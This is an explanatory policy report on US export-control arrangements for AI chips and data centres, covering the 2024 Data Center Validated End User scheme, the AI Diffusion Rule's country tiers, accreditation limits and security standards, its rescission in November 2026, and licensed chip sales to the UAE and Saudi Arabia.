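Australia offers companies a choice between the first two arrangements. With "partial" access, which Australia certifies, a company can supply any Australian, British or American recipient in the three countries, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *Access Types* (2024). With "full" access, which also requires American certification, it can handle more sensitive goods controlled under ITAR, but can exchange them only with other approved parties.

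An exporter is easier to punish than the recipient because it falls under the licensing government's own courts, and it knows exactly what it is selling. But it loses track of the goods soon after delivery. This matters more for a server full of AI chips, which the buyer can resell or rent to somebody else, than for a gearbox that a customer fits into one aircraft. For chips, the recipient's promises are more useful than the exporter's, and exporter checks are best at catching false addresses and implausible orders before shipment.

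Recipients' promises are hard to enforce from abroad, but a partner government can inspect sites, consult security records and prosecute under its own law. It also wants its companies to win business, so there is a good case for letting the exporting government make the final decision, as DDTC does. Dual vetting takes longer and makes a company's access depend on how its own government administers the process. Australia got more than twice as many companies onto the list as Britain under the same American rule. ADS attributed part of the gap to how Australia transferred companies already approved under an older defence trade treaty.

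Open conditions cost less to run than a list and treat new and established companies the same. They suit cases like EU007, where an exporter can confirm the crucial fact, who owns the recipient, from documents. Judging whether a recipient is likely to divert goods requires intelligence that exporters don't have. A government can share the result through a list without revealing the evidence, but the list has to be current when goods ship. When commenters asked the State Department to announce removals from the AUKUS list and connect the list to companies' screening software, the department replied that exporters were responsible for checking for changes and that it was exploring upgrades.

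### Encrypted data in the cloud

Defence companies store drawings and software on cloud servers, sometimes in other countries, and US law treats sending technical data abroad as an export. Both the ITAR and the EAR make an exception for encrypted data. The State Department created the ITAR exception in a 2019 rule, after which properly secured transmission or storage over foreign infrastructure no longer counted as an export (Federal Register, 2019).

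The data must be unclassified and protected by end-to-end encryption, so that it stays unreadable between the sender and the intended recipient and no third party has the means to decrypt it. The encryption must meet a US government standard or be at least as strong as the 128-bit version of AES, a widely used cipher. Under the ITAR, nobody may intentionally send the data to or from Russia or a country under a US arms embargo, or store it there (Code of Federal Regulations, 2022).

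An American engineer can therefore keep encrypted missile drawings on a server in Ireland without a licence, but would need authorisation to give an Irish colleague the key to decrypt them. By the same logic, a cloud company that only stores AUKUS data it cannot read should not need to become an authorised user, whereas a contractor that opens the files would.

Other governments also focus on who can obtain the data. The EU's definition of an export includes making controlled software or technology available electronically to people outside the Union. Japan's trade ministry generally does not require a licence for a company to store its own data on a foreign server, unless the company knows the provider will read or use the data.

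These rules do not settle how to control rented computing power. The EAR exception, as published by BIS, covers "sending, taking, or storing" technology or software. It does not mention running calculations, and ordinary processors must decrypt data before working on it. If a foreign cloud provider holds the keys for that purpose, the encryption is no longer end-to-end.

The two kinds of control also guard against different things. The danger with missile drawings is that a foreign reader learns what they contain, and encryption prevents that. A Chinese AI company renting chips in Malaysia may upload only its own data and download only the model it has trained. Encrypting those transfers hides the data from the provider, but the company still gets full use of the chips, and the provider is less likely to find out what the company is doing with them.

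## The 2024 Data Center Validated End User authorisation

On 2 October 2024, BIS extended its Validated End User (VEU) programme to data centres. BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) renamed the existing scheme for companies in China and India "General VEU" and created a second type, Data Center VEU, which let exporters ship AI chips to approved operators without individual licences. In return, operators disclosed their customers as well as their own ownership and security, because a government has to rely on the company operating AI chips to learn who is renting them. This was the first standing US authorisation for chips whose vetting covered a cloud provider's customers.

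### Eligible places and goods

By 2024 the chip controls covered Country Groups D:1 and D:4 as well as the embargoed countries in D:5. BIS accepted that chips could go into "highly trusted environments" in some of these places. A data centre was eligible if it was in a destination that required a licence for controlled chips and was not in D:5. Data centres in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates were therefore eligible. Those in Malaysia were not, because most of them could still buy the chips without a licence and did not need the authorisation.

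BIS gave no separate reason for excluding D:5. The rule's preamble describes foreign adversaries' efforts to obtain advanced chips for military AI and refers to Chinese work on mass surveillance and intelligent weapons. A standing permission for data centres in China would have defeated the purpose of the controls, and the General VEU programme had already shown that Beijing could delay inspections.

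The exclusion depended on the data centre's location. It did not mention Macau, which BIS usually treats like a D:5 country, or Chinese-owned companies operating elsewhere. The agencies could refuse such applicants during vetting, and BIS explicitly excluded both in more detailed terms in January 2025.

The authorisation could cover any item on the US control list that needed a licence for the destination and was necessary for a data centre, so an operator could receive controlled networking equipment along with its servers. BIS excluded items controlled for missile-technology or crime-control reasons, as it had in the older programme, and also excluded the "600 series", a group of military items regulated under the EAR. The law firm Nixon Peabody (2024) noted that each shipment had to match the items, company name and address in the operator's entry.

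After delivery, the operator could move servers only between its own authorised sites in the same country, and needed separate permission to send them abroad. For data centres, BIS barred only the activities in part 744 of the EAR, which contains the end-use controls on weapons of mass destruction and on certain military uses. General VEUs in China, by contrast, could use what they received only for civilian purposes.

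### Application and decision

As under General VEU, either the operator or a supplier could apply, and any one of the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy Departments could block an application in the End-User Review Committee. Besides the factors it already weighed, the committee considered the operator's plans for future technology and its ability to prevent diversion of chips and misuse of computing power. It could also ask to see the site before deciding.

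A successful applicant received a letter listing the permitted goods and the conditions, which the agencies tailored to the risks of each case. A refused operator faced no new licence requirement and remained eligible to receive goods under ordinary licences, although four US departments would by then have seen its security plans and customer list.

### The application file

The file opened with the same material as a General VEU application. BIS then required ten more items from data centres.

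The most unusual requirement was a list of current and potential customers, which the operator had to supply unless a law or another exceptional circumstance prevented it. An established cloud company could compile this list from its accounts, though it might run to thousands of names. An operator still raising money for its first building could name only prospects. BIS did not define "customer", so it was unclear whether an operator that sold capacity to a reseller also had to name the reseller's buyers.

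The operator had to describe its subsidiaries, joint ventures and links to governments or armed forces, and report any dealings with organisations on the Entity List or BIS's list of military end users. The preamble also includes several sanctions lists kept by the Treasury and State Departments. The binding list of required information omits these, but a careful applicant would have covered them too.

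The operator had to explain why it needed each controlled item and show, in a "technology control plan", how much computing power each intended use required. An operator asking for a hundred eight-chip H100 servers, for example, would have had to say what work would use all 800 chips. Officials could then compare later orders with the stated need, which partly addresses the Wisconsin Project's warning that an approved company could order more than it needed and pass on the surplus. This check works less well for a cloud company, whose needs depend on customers it has not yet signed.

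For each site, the operator described its physical security and the limits on access to its computer systems. BIS gave round-the-clock monitoring and oversight by an outside firm as examples. A separate item covered the procedures for letting employees into the building and letting them log in. Login access matters as well as physical access because an administrator may be able to assign chips to an unapproved user remotely.

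The technology control plan was part of a wider information security plan, which also covered cybersecurity, activity logs, staff vetting and incident handling. Cloud providers had to describe the standard configuration of the systems they rented out, how they identified tenants and how they controlled each tenant's access. Another item covered the network's design and service providers.

The supply-chain requirement may have been the hardest to satisfy. The operator needed a plan to keep Chinese-origin equipment out of the data centre and Chinese vendors out of its supply chain. The preamble refers more loosely to "prohibited" technology and vendors. Read literally, the binding text would rule out Chinese-made cooling units as well as network switches, and few operators could promise that.

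The last item was an overview of the operator's export-control training and compliance procedures.

### Assurances from the host government

An operator could not complete the process alone, because the agencies would consider whether the host country had given the United States assurances about the safe and secure use of the technology. An interested company's government would "need to engage the Commerce and State Departments" to make them. This requirement appears in the preamble, not among the items in the file. BIS was less definite in its press release, *Commerce Updates Validated End User (VEU) Program for Eligible Data Centers* (2024), where it wrote that the programme "may include" such assurances.

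Involving the host government early was a sensible response to the dispute over inspections in China. But BIS did not say what a government had to promise. It might have to admit American inspectors at short notice, prosecute smugglers, or merely state its support for the project. The arrangement also let a government hold back a company it disliked by refusing to give assurances, or by giving them only for a domestic company it favoured.

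### From descriptions to minimum standards

In October 2024, BIS asked data center operators to describe their security but set no minimum standard. It set one on 15 January 2025 in the AI Diffusion Rule, which also split Validated End User status into two classes, one for operators working in many countries and one for those working in a single country. BIS's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748* contains the terms.

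| Subject | October 2024 application | January 2025 terms |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Describe owners and any government or military links | No ownership, control or influence connected with Macau or a D:5 country |
| Buildings | Describe physical security at each site | No windows in server areas; constant guard patrols, or intrusion detection with a 15-minute response |
| Cybersecurity | Submit a plan | Meet the "FedRAMP High" standard, with yearly confirmation by an accredited outside assessor |
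| Staff | Describe access procedures | No unescorted access for people who have worked for a government, military or intelligence service based in Macau or a D:5 country |
| Supply chain | Plan to keep out Chinese equipment and vendors | No dependence on advanced chips or networking equipment from companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country |
| Host government | Assurances expected | Formal arrangement with the United States for the single-country class |

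FedRAMP High is the US government's strictest set of security requirements for the cloud services its agencies use. BIS also imposed duties that were not in the application file. Operators had to agree a security plan with the chip supplier for each shipment, inspect the goods on arrival and report theft, loss or tampering within 30 days. They needed procedures to prevent anyone from seizing the chips, and hardware and software that could detect tampering. They also had to dispose of chips at the end of their life in a way that others could verify.

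Most of these terms were more demanding, but the supply-chain rule became narrower and more realistic. An operator could keep its Chinese cooling units if it did not depend on Chinese companies for advanced chips or the networking equipment that connects them. It also had to stop depending on equipment and services that US telecommunications regulators list as security risks.

Fixed standards let an operator estimate its costs before it applies, and an outside assessor can check compliance without waiting for American officials to visit. They work better for physical security, such as windows and guards, than for customers' conduct, because no assessor can certify in advance what a future tenant will do. The standards were also never tested, because BIS never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule.

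### Reports and site visits after approval

Exporters needed a certificate of compliance from the operator, as under General VEU. They also told the operator in writing which goods they were sending under the authorisation, so that it knew which ones carried conditions.

The operator then reported to BIS twice a year, by 15 July for the first half and by 15 January for the second. Each report covered the operator's stock of goods received under the authorisation, when they arrived and who took delivery. It also listed current customers and described how customers were using the computing power. Regular reporting by the recipient was new, because general VEU relied on yearly reports from suppliers.

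Companies that reexported goods to the data centre, such as a distributor shipping from a third country, filed their own reports on the same dates, giving the quantity, value and classification of the goods. Officials could compare these reports with the operator's stock list and ask about any missing servers.

US officials could examine the operator's records on site and check whether it was meeting the conditions of its authorisation. BIS did not specify when these visits would take place or how much notice inspectors had to give. Between visits, BIS relied on the operator to promptly report any material change to the information in its application. As with General VEU, the agencies could revoke the status.

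### Control over remote users

The reporting duties gave BIS information about people over whom it claimed little direct authority. In 2009 it had issued an advisory opinion that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the EAR, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Saudi operator could generally rent chips to a Chinese company without a US licence, as long as it did not also hand over controlled software or technology.

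Data Center VEU worked around this by attaching conditions to the supply of chips. BIS's examples included denying access to anyone working for a company or country of concern, or for a party on the Entity List. An operator might also have to promise not to supply those companies or countries with computing power above certain thresholds. BIS did not state the thresholds in the rule, so the agencies could set different ones for each operator.

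This approach regulated customers indirectly, through the operator, which was the only company that needed US government approval. It could not cover operators that had already bought enough chips or that never applied. Authorised operators still decided which customers to accept, and BIS did not specify which documents they should collect or how far up a customer's chain of ownership they should check.

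The reports could also lag by more than six months. A customer that signed up on 1 January might not appear in one until 15 July, by which time it could have finished training a model. Because the operator had to list its "current" customers, one that came and went between reports might never appear. The operator's logs could still reveal it, but only if an inspector checked them. The operator might also have had to report an important new customer sooner as a material change, but BIS did not say when a new customer counted as a material change.

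A duty to notify BIS before giving a large customer access would have closed most of this gap. It would need a threshold, because applying it to small customers who rent a few chips by the hour would have brought back the delay that accreditation was meant to remove.

### Cost, disclosure and delay

In 2007, BIS published replies to objections. The 2024 rule contains none because BIS issued it as a final rule without first asking for comments, which export-control law allows, but its terms raise some of the same problems.

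BIS argued that the cost was justified because an operator would meet strict requirements once, and exporters would then avoid many separate licence applications. In its paperwork estimate, BIS assumed ten applications at 29.4 minutes each, or less than five hours in total. The 29.4 minutes is its standard figure for submitting a form and cannot include writing a cybersecurity plan or training staff. The real costs are largely fixed, so the scheme suited operators that expected to keep buying. A company that wanted one small order would do better with an ordinary licence.

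Data Center VEU could expose exporters' best customers, as the 2007 list had, because BIS would publish the name and location of each approved data centre. It also raised a new concern, that an operator's own customers might not want a foreign government to know what they were running. Applicants could omit information that the law prohibited them from disclosing. The requirements for half-yearly reports included no such exception, although operators had to supply the information only "as appropriate".

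The committee's 30-day limit started only once it had a complete application, and BIS set no deadline for the host government's assurances. An operator in a country that had no existing understanding with the US government could therefore have waited much longer than the 90 days BIS normally allows for a licence. The first approval in each country would probably have been the slowest, because later applicants could have relied on the same assurances.

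### Approvals and present legal status

It is not clear that any operator completed the process. An approval would be public, because BIS has to add the data centre to the VEU list in the EAR. The list printed with the October 2024 rule contained only General VEUs, but the scheme had opened that day. BIS's summary of its November 2026 rule does not mention an approved data centre, but this is weak evidence that none was approved, because the summary does not mention Data Center VEU at all.

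The scheme was poorly timed. BIS published new terms for it fifteen weeks after opening it, and in May 2025 announced that it would not enforce the rule that contained them. Operators considering an application in early 2025 had to guess which standards the committee would apply, and after May they also had to guess whether the new administration wanted the scheme at all.

BIS nevertheless left the text in place. The application requirements for data centres, in BIS's *Supplement No. 8 to Part 748*, were still in the regulations in June 2026, and the January 2025 security terms were still there in late August.

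The rule of 19 November 2026 amended part 748, which contained both the original October 2024 scheme and the January 2025 terms. BIS describes this part of the rule as a formal rescission of the regulations implementing the AI Diffusion Rule. By that description, the January 2025 terms should go, but the original scheme could remain because BIS had created it in a separate rule. The investment analyst Gayed (2026) gives two accounts of the change in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*. In one, BIS abolished the caps on data-centre VEUs, and in the other it removed the whole Data Center VEU framework from section 748.15. The first fits BIS's description better, but the second is more specific about the text that changed. It is therefore uncertain whether the October 2024 scheme survives.

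The answer matters most in Malaysia and the four other countries that BIS added to the chip controls on the same day. Under the October 2024 text, a destination becomes eligible when controlled chips start to need a licence there, so if that text survives, data centres in all five countries became eligible for accreditation as soon as the new requirement took effect. If BIS deleted it, operators there without an American parent have to rely on their suppliers' individual licences.

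## Company-wide accreditation in the AI Diffusion Rule and in later bills

The October 2024 scheme tied accreditation to particular data centres, which suited an operator with one or two sites better than a cloud company with dozens. In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, under which a single approval could cover a company's data centres in most of the world. In return, the company had to accept numerical limits on where it could put its chips. BIS never enforced the rule.

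### Three groups of countries

Before the rule, most of the world could buy top-tier AI chips without a licence. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) extended the licence requirement to every country and then relaxed it for buyers that BIS considered less risky. BIS explained that Chinese companies had used subsidiaries in uncontrolled countries to buy chips. The result was three groups of countries, which the law firm Perkins Coie calls tiers:

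- Tier 1 was the United States and 18 allies and partners. Ten were EU members (Germany, France, Italy, Spain, the Netherlands, Belgium, Ireland, Denmark, Sweden and Finland), and the others were the United Kingdom, Norway, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand.
- Tier 3 was Macau and the countries in Group D:5, including China and Russia.
- Tier 2 was everywhere else, from Poland and Switzerland to India, Malaysia and Saudi Arabia.

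A company with both its headquarters and its data centre in tier 1 could buy chips under a licence exception. It signed a certificate promising not to pass the chips to companies from outside tier 1, or rent them to such companies for training the most advanced models. The seller had to send BIS the certificate only if the buyer was receiving a total of 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s. BIS left its existing restrictions on tier 3 in place.

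Buyers in tier 2 could obtain chips through a small-order exception, a licence or accreditation. The exception let each buyer receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s. For more than that, the exporter could apply for a licence, which BIS would review with a presumption of approval until the country had used up its allocation. After that, BIS would refuse applications. Each tier 2 country was allocated 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, about 50,000 H100s, and BIS could double this if the country's government gave satisfactory security assurances.

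BIS meant these quantities to keep ordinary buyers well behind the leading AI developers. It set the threshold for the most advanced models at 10²⁶ training operations. If an H100 achieves 40% of its peak 16-bit rate, 1,700 of them would take about 4.7 years to perform that many operations, but 50,000 would take about two months. A country that put its whole allocation in one cluster could have trained a model above the threshold, so BIS also restricted what accredited companies could do with their chips.

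The small-order limit applied to a buyer's ultimate parent, so a corporate group could not multiply its allowance by ordering through subsidiaries. But small orders needed no licence, and BIS counted only licensed chips towards a country's three-year allocation. Thirty unrelated buyers could therefore have imported more chips in one year than the entire allocation.

Chips for accredited companies did not count towards the allocation either, according to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. Without accreditation, an American cloud company building in Malaysia would have had to compete with local companies for the same 50,000 H100s. BIS wrote in the rule that it intended the allocations partly to encourage companies to seek accreditation.

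### Universal and National status

The rule divided data-centre accreditation into Universal Validated End User and National Validated End User status.

| | Universal | National |
|---|---|---|
| Who could apply | Companies whose ultimate parent had its headquarters in tier 1 | Companies from anywhere except tier 3 |
| Where one approval applied | Any country outside tier 3 | One country |
| Limit on chips | Shares of the company's total computing power | A fixed TPP cap for each company in each country |
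| Conditions | The published standards only | The published standards, plus any that the agencies added for that location |
| Customer list | No | With the application and twice a year |

The owner of the chips had to apply for accreditation. If another company operated them, that company needed accreditation too, so an investment fund could not buy the servers and hire an unvetted operator. Landlords and security contractors did not need accreditation, but the applicant had to identify them and might have to obtain written assurances from them.

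BIS still had a say in a company's decisions after granting it universal status. The holder had to notify BIS 180 days before the first chips left for a new data centre, and 60 days before moving chips between countries. BIS could require a licence for the move or set extra conditions for entering the country. While BIS updated the public list, the holder could show suppliers its authorisation letter. Holders of either status could ask BIS to publish a corporate address instead of the data centre's location.

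National status depended more on the host government. The eligibility standards required an arrangement between that government and the United States, although another part of the rule stated only that the agencies "may" seek assurances. If either government ended the arrangement, BIS could revoke National status in that country and stop Universal holders from operating there too. An American company that met every standard could therefore have lost access because of a diplomatic dispute.

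National applicants also had to explain how they would show that the chips had stayed in the approved country. BIS suggested measuring the time a chip took to answer a message from a secure server nearby. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within two milliseconds means that the chip is no more than 200 kilometres away. A slow reply doesn't prove that the chip is far away, because congestion can delay a message between two machines in the same city.

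### Planning sites for a million H100s

A Universal holder could put no more than 25% of its computing power outside tier 1, and no more than 7% in any one country outside tier 1. A holder headquartered in the United States also had to keep at least 50% in the United States. BIS calculated these shares from the total processing performance (TPP) of all the top-tier chips that the company, its parents and its subsidiaries owned.

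Suppose an American provider owns computing power equal to 1,000,000 H100s. It must keep at least 500,000 in the United States. It can place up to 250,000 in tier 2, with no more than 70,000 in each country, so it needs at least four tier 2 countries to use the full amount. One plan that reaches all three limits is:

| Location | H100-equivalents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 500,000 | 50% |
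| Germany | 150,000 | 15% |
| Japan | 100,000 | 10% |
| India | 70,000 | 7% |
| Malaysia | 70,000 | 7% |
| United Arab Emirates | 70,000 | 7% |
| Brazil | 40,000 | 4% |

To add 10,000 H100s in Malaysia, the provider would also need to install about 133,000 more in other countries, including at least 71,000 in the United States. A Japanese provider of the same size would have more freedom, because it could spread at least 750,000 H100s among tier 1 countries as it liked, with no minimum for Japan.

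A company could also exceed the limits by reducing its computing power in the United States. If the American provider scrapped 100,000 old H100s there, its foreign share would rise from 50% to about 56%. BIS prohibited companies from transferring or installing chips beyond the limits, but did not specify whether a company that exceeded them in this way had to bring chips back.

The limits made Universal status almost useless to a small provider in tier 2. A company with 20,000 H100s could place only 1,400 in Malaysia, fewer than the small-order exception would let it buy in a year. The percentage limits most helped the few companies that already had very large numbers of chips in the United States.

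### The National cap

BIS gave each National holder a cap that rose every quarter until 2027. The cap applied to the total the holder had installed in a country, so replacing broken or retired chips didn't use up more of it.

| Period | Cap per company in each country (TPP) | Approximate H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, first quarter | 633,000,000 | 40,000 |
| 2025, second quarter | 949,500,000 | 60,000 |
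| 2025, third quarter | 1,266,000,000 | 80,000 |
| 2025, fourth quarter | 1,582,500,000 | 100,000 |
| 2026, first quarter | 1,899,000,000 | 120,000 |
| 2026, second quarter | 2,690,250,000 | 170,000 |
| 2026, third quarter | 3,481,500,000 | 220,000 |
| 2026, fourth quarter | 4,272,750,000 | 270,000 |
| 2027, all year | 5,064,000,000 | 320,000 |

BIS set the cap to keep each holder about 12 months, or one generation, behind the cluster size it expected the most advanced models to need. It did not limit the number of holders in a country, so the cap would have done little to restrict a country with several willing applicants. For example, five accredited companies in Malaysia could together have installed 1.35 million H100s by the end of 2026, compared with the country's allocation of 50,000 for licensed buyers.

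In a single country, National status could allow more chips than Universal status. At the end of 2026, a Malaysian company with National status could have held 270,000 H100s in Malaysia, while the American provider in the example could have held 70,000 there under Universal status. The American company could also have applied for National status, but it would have had to get a separate approval for each country and give BIS its customer list. Holding both statuses would probably not have helped, because the 7% limit applied to everything a Universal holder owned. A provider would have needed more than about 3.9 million H100s for 7% of its fleet to exceed the National cap for that quarter.

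### Security duties

Both classes had to meet the fixed standards that BIS published with the rule. These included windowless server rooms, yearly outside assessments against FedRAMP High, and requirements that extended well beyond the data centre. Holders had until January 2026 to comply with the standards for site security, AI-specific cybersecurity and staff.

Holders had to follow the National Security Agency's guidance on deploying AI systems securely and log how people used their systems, including any tools for further training of a model. They also had to vet everyone with access to the building or its systems and run a programme to detect insiders who might steal data or help a prohibited user. Someone who had worked for a Chinese private company could receive unescorted access only after extra checks for continuing ties or obligations.

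The supply-chain duties included tracking chips in transit and excluding certain Chinese equipment. A holder and its whole corporate group also had to avoid ties, including joint research, with military or intelligence users covered by the EAR. Foreign holders had to obey US restrictions on investing in Chinese technology as if they were American. A Malaysian operator might have found these investment restrictions harder to accept than physical security requirements.

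Holders had to report shares held by companies based in tier 3 and loans from them. BIS exempted small stakes in companies listed on tier 1 stock exchanges, but only below 1% or $1 million, whichever was lower. For a company worth $1 trillion, $1 million is 0.0001%. A large listed cloud company would have struggled to identify every such stake, since shares change hands constantly and often through intermediaries.

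The strictest technical duties covered model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model on suitable hardware without paying to train it. BIS added a licence requirement for the unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, except models less capable than the best model with public weights. Accredited companies could store controlled weights in tier 1, or in tier 2 facilities that tier 1 companies owned or operated.

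Holders had to keep these weights on devices that no other organisation used and limit how fast data could leave through each interface. If somebody could extract the weights through an interface in six months or less, the holder had to restrict that interface to a narrow set of permitted requests. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. A thief could copy that in six months at about 127 kilobytes per second, far slower than a home broadband connection. Almost every useful interface to a large model would therefore have needed this restriction.

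### Customers from China and other D:5 countries

An accredited company could not transfer chips to anyone located or headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country without BIS's permission. It also had to make sure nobody used its chips to support those countries' armed forces or intelligence services, or for censorship, unlawful surveillance and other human rights abuses.

The restrictions on renting out chips were narrower. A holder needed BIS's permission to train a model above the 10²⁶ threshold for any company from outside tier 1, so an Indian developer faced the same restriction as a Chinese one. BIS expressly allowed holders to rent out chips for inference (running a trained model). BIS would prohibit this only if it imposed equivalent restrictions on data centres in the United States.

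A civilian Chinese company could therefore have rented thousands of chips from an accredited provider in Malaysia to run its chatbot, or to train a model below the threshold. BIS might not have learned about the customer from routine reports, because it required regular customer lists only from National holders. The October 2024 terms had required such lists from every accredited data centre.

The training limit was also difficult to apply. At 40% of peak speed, 16,000 H100s would take about six months to reach 10²⁶ operations. A provider could notice a rental of that size, but a customer could split the work between several providers or present it as several smaller projects. BIS banned training an advanced model "in whole or in part", which made splitting the work a breach, but each provider would still have seen only its own part.

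### Arguments over the design

BIS based the design on three competing concerns. Exporting advanced chips or models creates some risk of theft, even when the buyer is a trusted company in an allied country. But the world cannot get the full benefit of AI unless foreign companies can obtain large numbers of chips, and American developers may need big clusters abroad to keep their lead. Universal status let those developers expand overseas while keeping most of their computing power in the United States and allied countries.

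Limits set as shares stay meaningful as the industry grows. The National caps instead depended on BIS's forecast of how quickly the largest clusters would grow, and could have become too loose or too tight within a year. BIS argued that publishing the figures through 2027 gave companies predictability.

Chipmakers objected to the loss of sales. Nvidia called the rule misguided and argued that it would weaken American competitiveness. Oracle, an American cloud company, warned that the rule would hand much of the world market to Chinese suppliers. The speed of that shift would have depended on how many advanced chips those suppliers could make. The risk was greater over several years, since a country with a fixed quota of American chips has good reason to help another supplier grow.

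Microsoft's objection was more limited. In February 2025 its president, Brad Smith, urged the Trump administration to drop the quotas for tier 2 countries and keep the security standards. Microsoft had a commercial interest in this, but the distinction between quotas and standards is sound. Security standards reduce the chance that somebody steals or misuses a chip, whereas quotas limit how much computing power a country's companies can have even if they handle every chip properly.

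Partner governments disliked the tiers. The European Commission protested because the rule put ten EU members in tier 1 and the other 17 in tier 2, although the EU is a single market. A Polish cloud company could not have used the tier 1 exception even for a data centre in Germany. The uniform allocation was also hard to defend because it gave India, with more than 1.4 billion people, the same number of licensed chips as Malta.

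BIS could have answered some of these complaints by moving countries between tiers or raising their allocations. It could do less about the complaint that the United States was deciding how much AI computing power friendly countries could have, because that was the purpose of the quotas.

### From non-enforcement to rescission

The accreditation provisions took effect in January 2025, and later that month exporters received a customs filing code for each class, according to the notice *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPES C76* (2025). Companies did not have to comply with most of the rule until 15 May. On 13 May, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule, stop enforcing it in the meantime and issue a replacement, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. BIS also warned that day that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips risked breaching US export controls. The warning addressed the risk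 of losing customers to Chinese suppliers more directly than the repeal did.

The Commerce Department called the policies behind the AI Diffusion Rule "ill-conceived and counterproductive", according to GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). At Senator Elizabeth Warren's request, GAO examined the department's announcement about enforcement of the rule. Commerce argued that it had only described how it would use its enforcement discretion, but GAO disagreed because the department had suspended the rule for everyone. GAO concluded that the announcement was itself a rule, so Commerce had to submit it to Congress before it could take effect. It also concluded that the AI Diffusion Rule was still legally in force.

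GAO's decision left exporters with some legal risk. The law firm Pillsbury advised them to keep checking transactions against the rule, because the government has five years to bring a case for a violation. It would have been difficult to prosecute a company for relying on a public promise of non-enforcement, but a later administration was not bound to keep that promise. Operators deciding whether to pay to meet the security standards also had to consider that the accreditation might no longer exist by the time they finished the work.

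BIS said in the government's regulatory agenda in 2025 that it planned to replace the AI Diffusion Rule with a more streamlined framework, and in February 2026 it sent a final rule called "AI Action Plan Implementation" for White House review, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB* (2026). BIS formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule on 19 November, in the same rule that introduced controls on remote access.

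BIS removed several licence exceptions and the licence requirement for model weights. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS kept an exception for companies that make or store chips, and the provision that applies US rules to many foreign-made AI chips regardless of destination. The country allocations and the Universal and National limits were never tested in practice, so there is no evidence of how many companies would have accepted the terms or whether the limits would have reduced diversion.

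### Trusted American companies in Congress

Two bills in Congress proposed a narrower form of company-wide accreditation. Under both, an American company that meets conditions on security, ownership and audits would count as a "trusted United States person". It would be exempt from some chip licensing requirements for overseas data centres outside China and other countries of concern.

The GAIN AI Act, sponsored by Senator Jim Banks, would mainly have required chipmakers to offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to countries of concern. The exemption would have let large American cloud companies keep supplying their own foreign sites, which made the bill easier for them to support. Nvidia opposed it. The Senate included the bill in its version of the 2026 defence act in October 2025, but negotiators left it out of the final act that December.

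The AI OVERWATCH Act would give Congress the power to review and block sales of advanced chips to China and other adversaries, much as it can with major arms sales. Its sponsor is Representative Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee.

Neither exemption has an equivalent of National status, so a Malaysian operator could not qualify even if it met the same security standards. Companies from Germany or Japan, which could have applied for Universal status in 2025, would also have to use other routes. An American company would still have to qualify for its exemption, whereas the November 2026 rule excludes American-owned buyers without vetting them. Mast's committee approved the AI OVERWATCH Act by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026.

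## Licences for large data centres in the Gulf

After BIS stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, a Gulf company that wanted thousands of top-tier chips still needed licences for them. Data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia were eligible for the October 2024 accreditation scheme, which BIS had left in the regulations. The US government instead negotiated with the two countries and attached conditions to individual licences. The main recipients were Microsoft and the Abu Dhabi AI company G42 in the UAE, and Humain, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund. In July 2026 BIS let approved recipients in the UAE obtain chips without a licence.

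### Microsoft's agreement with G42

The Biden administration supported a partnership between Microsoft and G42 in 2024 while tightening chip controls more generally, according to *U.S. AI Statecraft* from Georgetown University's CSET. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board, according to Semafor's *Microsoft expands in UAE with $15.2B in investment* (2025).

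In April 2024 the companies also signed an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, which, despite its name, is a contract between the two private companies. They drafted it in consultation with both governments. Microsoft (2025) says the agreement requires both companies to meet or exceed US standards for cybersecurity, physical security, export controls, data protection and know-your-customer checks. Microsoft also consulted members of both parties in Congress and adapted the agreement to their suggestions.

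Microsoft's account lists the subjects the agreement covers but not the specific standards or the penalties for a breach. As the other party to the contract, Microsoft would normally be responsible for enforcing it, but it is also G42's shareholder and business partner. Export licences give the US government more direct control, because BIS can revoke a licence or refuse the next one.

Microsoft was one of the few companies to obtain licences for the UAE under Biden. It used them to build up computing power there equal to 21,500 Nvidia A100 chips, using a mix of A100s, H100s and H200s. In September 2025 the Trump administration licensed Nvidia's much newer GB300s, equivalent to another 60,400 A100s. A GB300 processor performs 16-bit operations about eight times as fast as an A100, so the second approval probably covered around 7,500 processors. Microsoft says the new licences had "updated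 and stringent technology safeguards", but does not describe them.

### 35,000 chips each for G42 and Humain

The United States and the UAE agreed an AI cooperation framework in May 2025. Reuters reported at the time that a preliminary version would let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, with a fifth going to G42. BIS's later descriptions of the framework do not include this figure, but they do say that the UAE committed to matching its spending at home with investment in American AI infrastructure.

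On 19 November 2025 the US Department of Commerce authorised G42 and Humain to buy up to 35,000 GB300s each, or their equivalent. Both companies had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", according to the department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, which does not list them. BIS was still "engaging with the companies" about the requirements, so it may not have settled every detail by the time of the announcement.

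| Date | Recipient | Approved quantity | Approximate H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under the Biden administration | Microsoft, UAE | 21,500 A100-equivalents | 6,800 |
| September 2025 | Microsoft, UAE | 60,400 A100-equivalents | 19,000 |
| November 2025 | G42, UAE | Up to 35,000 GB300-equivalents | 88,000 |
| November 2025 | Humain, Saudi Arabia | Up to 35,000 GB300-equivalents | 88,000 |
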